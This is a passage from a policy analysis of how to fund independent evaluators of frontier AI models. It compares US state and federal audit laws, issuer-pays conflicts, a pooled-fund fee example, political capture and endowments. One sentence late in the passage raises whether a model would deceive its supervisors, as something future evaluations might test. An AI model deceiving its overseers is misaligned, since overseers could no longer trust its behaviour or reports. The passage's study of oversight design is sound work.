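Illinois's yearly audit law, SB 315, is the only state law in Kalkar and colleagues' comparison that requires developers to undergo an evaluation. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. It is unclear how independent an auditor can be if the developer hires and pays it.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency license verification organisations but does not require companies to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations for voluntary evaluations. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of the idea, and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence.

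Two federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also provide for audits twice a year, make the American centre now called CAISSI the main licensing body, and protect the auditors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

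Kalkar and colleagues identify no pooled fund in any of these laws or bills. Unless lawmakers add one, companies will probably pay their evaluators directly. A law that requires evaluations without changing who chooses the evaluator could make the problem worse, because it guarantees customers for lenient firms.

Some supporters of licensed evaluators want companies to choose their own evaluator. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards, companies opt in, and licensed organisations compete for their business. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that competition would produce a "race to the top" in evaluation, and lists legal protection and insurance cover among the possible rewards for taking part.

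Competition can improve evaluations if the customer wants an accurate answer. An insurer that has to pay for accidents would want one, and the German boiler association both inspected and insured boilers. But a developer that can use a pass to defend itself in court has a reason to prefer the evaluator most likely to pass it. Licensing can remove the worst evaluators, but government approval did not prevent this problem among credit rating agencies.

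### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year and divides the cost among five AI companies by revenue. Each company's fee is

fee = budget × company's revenue / total revenue.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Fee | Fee after A leaves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | – |
| B | $25 billion | $25 million | $46 million |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $27.6 million |
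| D | $8 billion | $8 million | $14.7 million |
| E | $2 billion | $2 million | $3.7 million |

Company A might leave because it goes bankrupt or stops developing the kind of model the law covers. The fund would then lose half its income but far less than half its costs. Suppose the fund spends $60 million on things all the evaluations share, such as test development and secure computers, and another $8 million on evaluating each of the five companies. Without A, its costs would fall only from $100 million to $92 million. The other four companies' fees would have to rise by 84%, from a total of $50 million to $92 million.

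The fund could instead use savings to spread the increase over three years. If fees stayed the same in the first year and then rose in three equal steps, the shortfalls would be $42 million, $28 million and $14 million. The fund would need $84 million in reserve, almost a full year's budget, and would have to keep it separate from the reserve for repeat tests. Otherwise, A's departure would leave nothing for investigating an accident.

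A company that pays half the budget can also pressure the fund by threatening to leave. Kalkar and colleagues' requirement that companies pay in advance would help, and a law could add a notice period. Capping any company's share would reduce the fund's dependence on it, but smaller rivals would have to pay more.

Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fee is based on capital spending, so a developer would pay it while building a dangerous model, even if it had no sales yet. But a developer that rented its computers could have very little capital spending and pay almost nothing.

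### Objections to a compulsory fund

Companies could still influence a fund they did not run, for example by persuading lawmakers to define risk so narrowly that most evaluations had no consequences. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

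The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends paying for safety specifications entirely from non-industry sources and using company money for shared testing equipment. This is stricter than Kalkar and colleagues' plan, in which company fees would also help develop test methods. Neither approach would do much about evaluators who have friends at a developer or hope to work for one later, so the fund would also need rules on recusal and changing jobs.

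Even a modest fee could use up much of a start-up's money. A sliding scale would help. The FDA, for example, can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. Exempting small firms from evaluation would be riskier than lowering their fees, because a small team can adapt an open-weight model for dangerous uses. Unlike an issuer-pays system, a pooled fund can cover the evaluation of a company that could not afford it.

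Political control is harder to prevent. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, so a compulsory fee does not make the board independent of the government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the commission. The Senate dropped that provision, but the commission's new chairman asked the board's chair to resign. An AI licensing body inside CAISSI would face similar pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were asked to report informally to the White House.

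Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body need not be part of the government. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees. A private body would be harder for a president to control directly, but it would still need a law to make companies pay, and Congress could repeal that law.

The procedure may also be too slow for AI. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. The Health Effects Institute published its reanalysis three years after the 1997 air standards, and at that rate about 18 models would be released in the same time. If the fund invited bids for every model, the developer might replace the model before anyone finished testing it.

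The fund could avoid much of this delay by assigning an evaluator to a company for several years to test each new model without another round of bidding. Koivula and Tlaie want these assignments to end after a set period so that the evaluator does not grow too close to the company. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators change their plans during a study if they documented the reasons, and would delay some legal requirements until reliable methods existed. Waiting for reliable methods is sensible, but companies might pay for years before the fund could clearly answer questions such as whether a model would deceive its supervisors.

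### Where an endowment would help

An endowment is money that an organisation invests so that it can spend part of the returns each year. If the organisation spends 4% of the endowment a year, about $16 million would have covered CASP's old grant of $639,000. A wealthy donor could plausibly give that much, and no agency could then have ended the contest by declining to renew a grant. At the same rate, the $100 million fund in the example above would need an endowment of $2.5 billion.

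Endowments therefore suit small programmes with steady costs, especially those whose findings might annoy a sponsor. They are less suitable for tests that become more expensive as AI improves. If costs rise by 20% a year and the endowment's payments rise by 3%, payments that cover all the costs at first will cover less than half of them after five years. An endowment also gives an evaluator no legal right to examine a model.

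If donors endow the evaluator with shares in AI companies, its income will depend on the success of the companies it tests unless it sells the shares. A company can also promise long-term support but give too little to sustain it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts. The money was meant to cover six years, and the board still relies on Meta to add to the trust.

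An endowment could be combined with compulsory fees. In the example, $1.5 billion would permanently cover the $60 million of shared costs, as long as those costs did not grow faster than the investments. Fees would then have to cover only the $8 million for evaluating each company. If fees were equal and A left, the fund's costs and income would both fall by $8 million. But equal fees would raise the smallest company's payment from $2 million to $8 million. Keeping its fee low would mean charging A more, and the fund would again depend partly on its largest payer.
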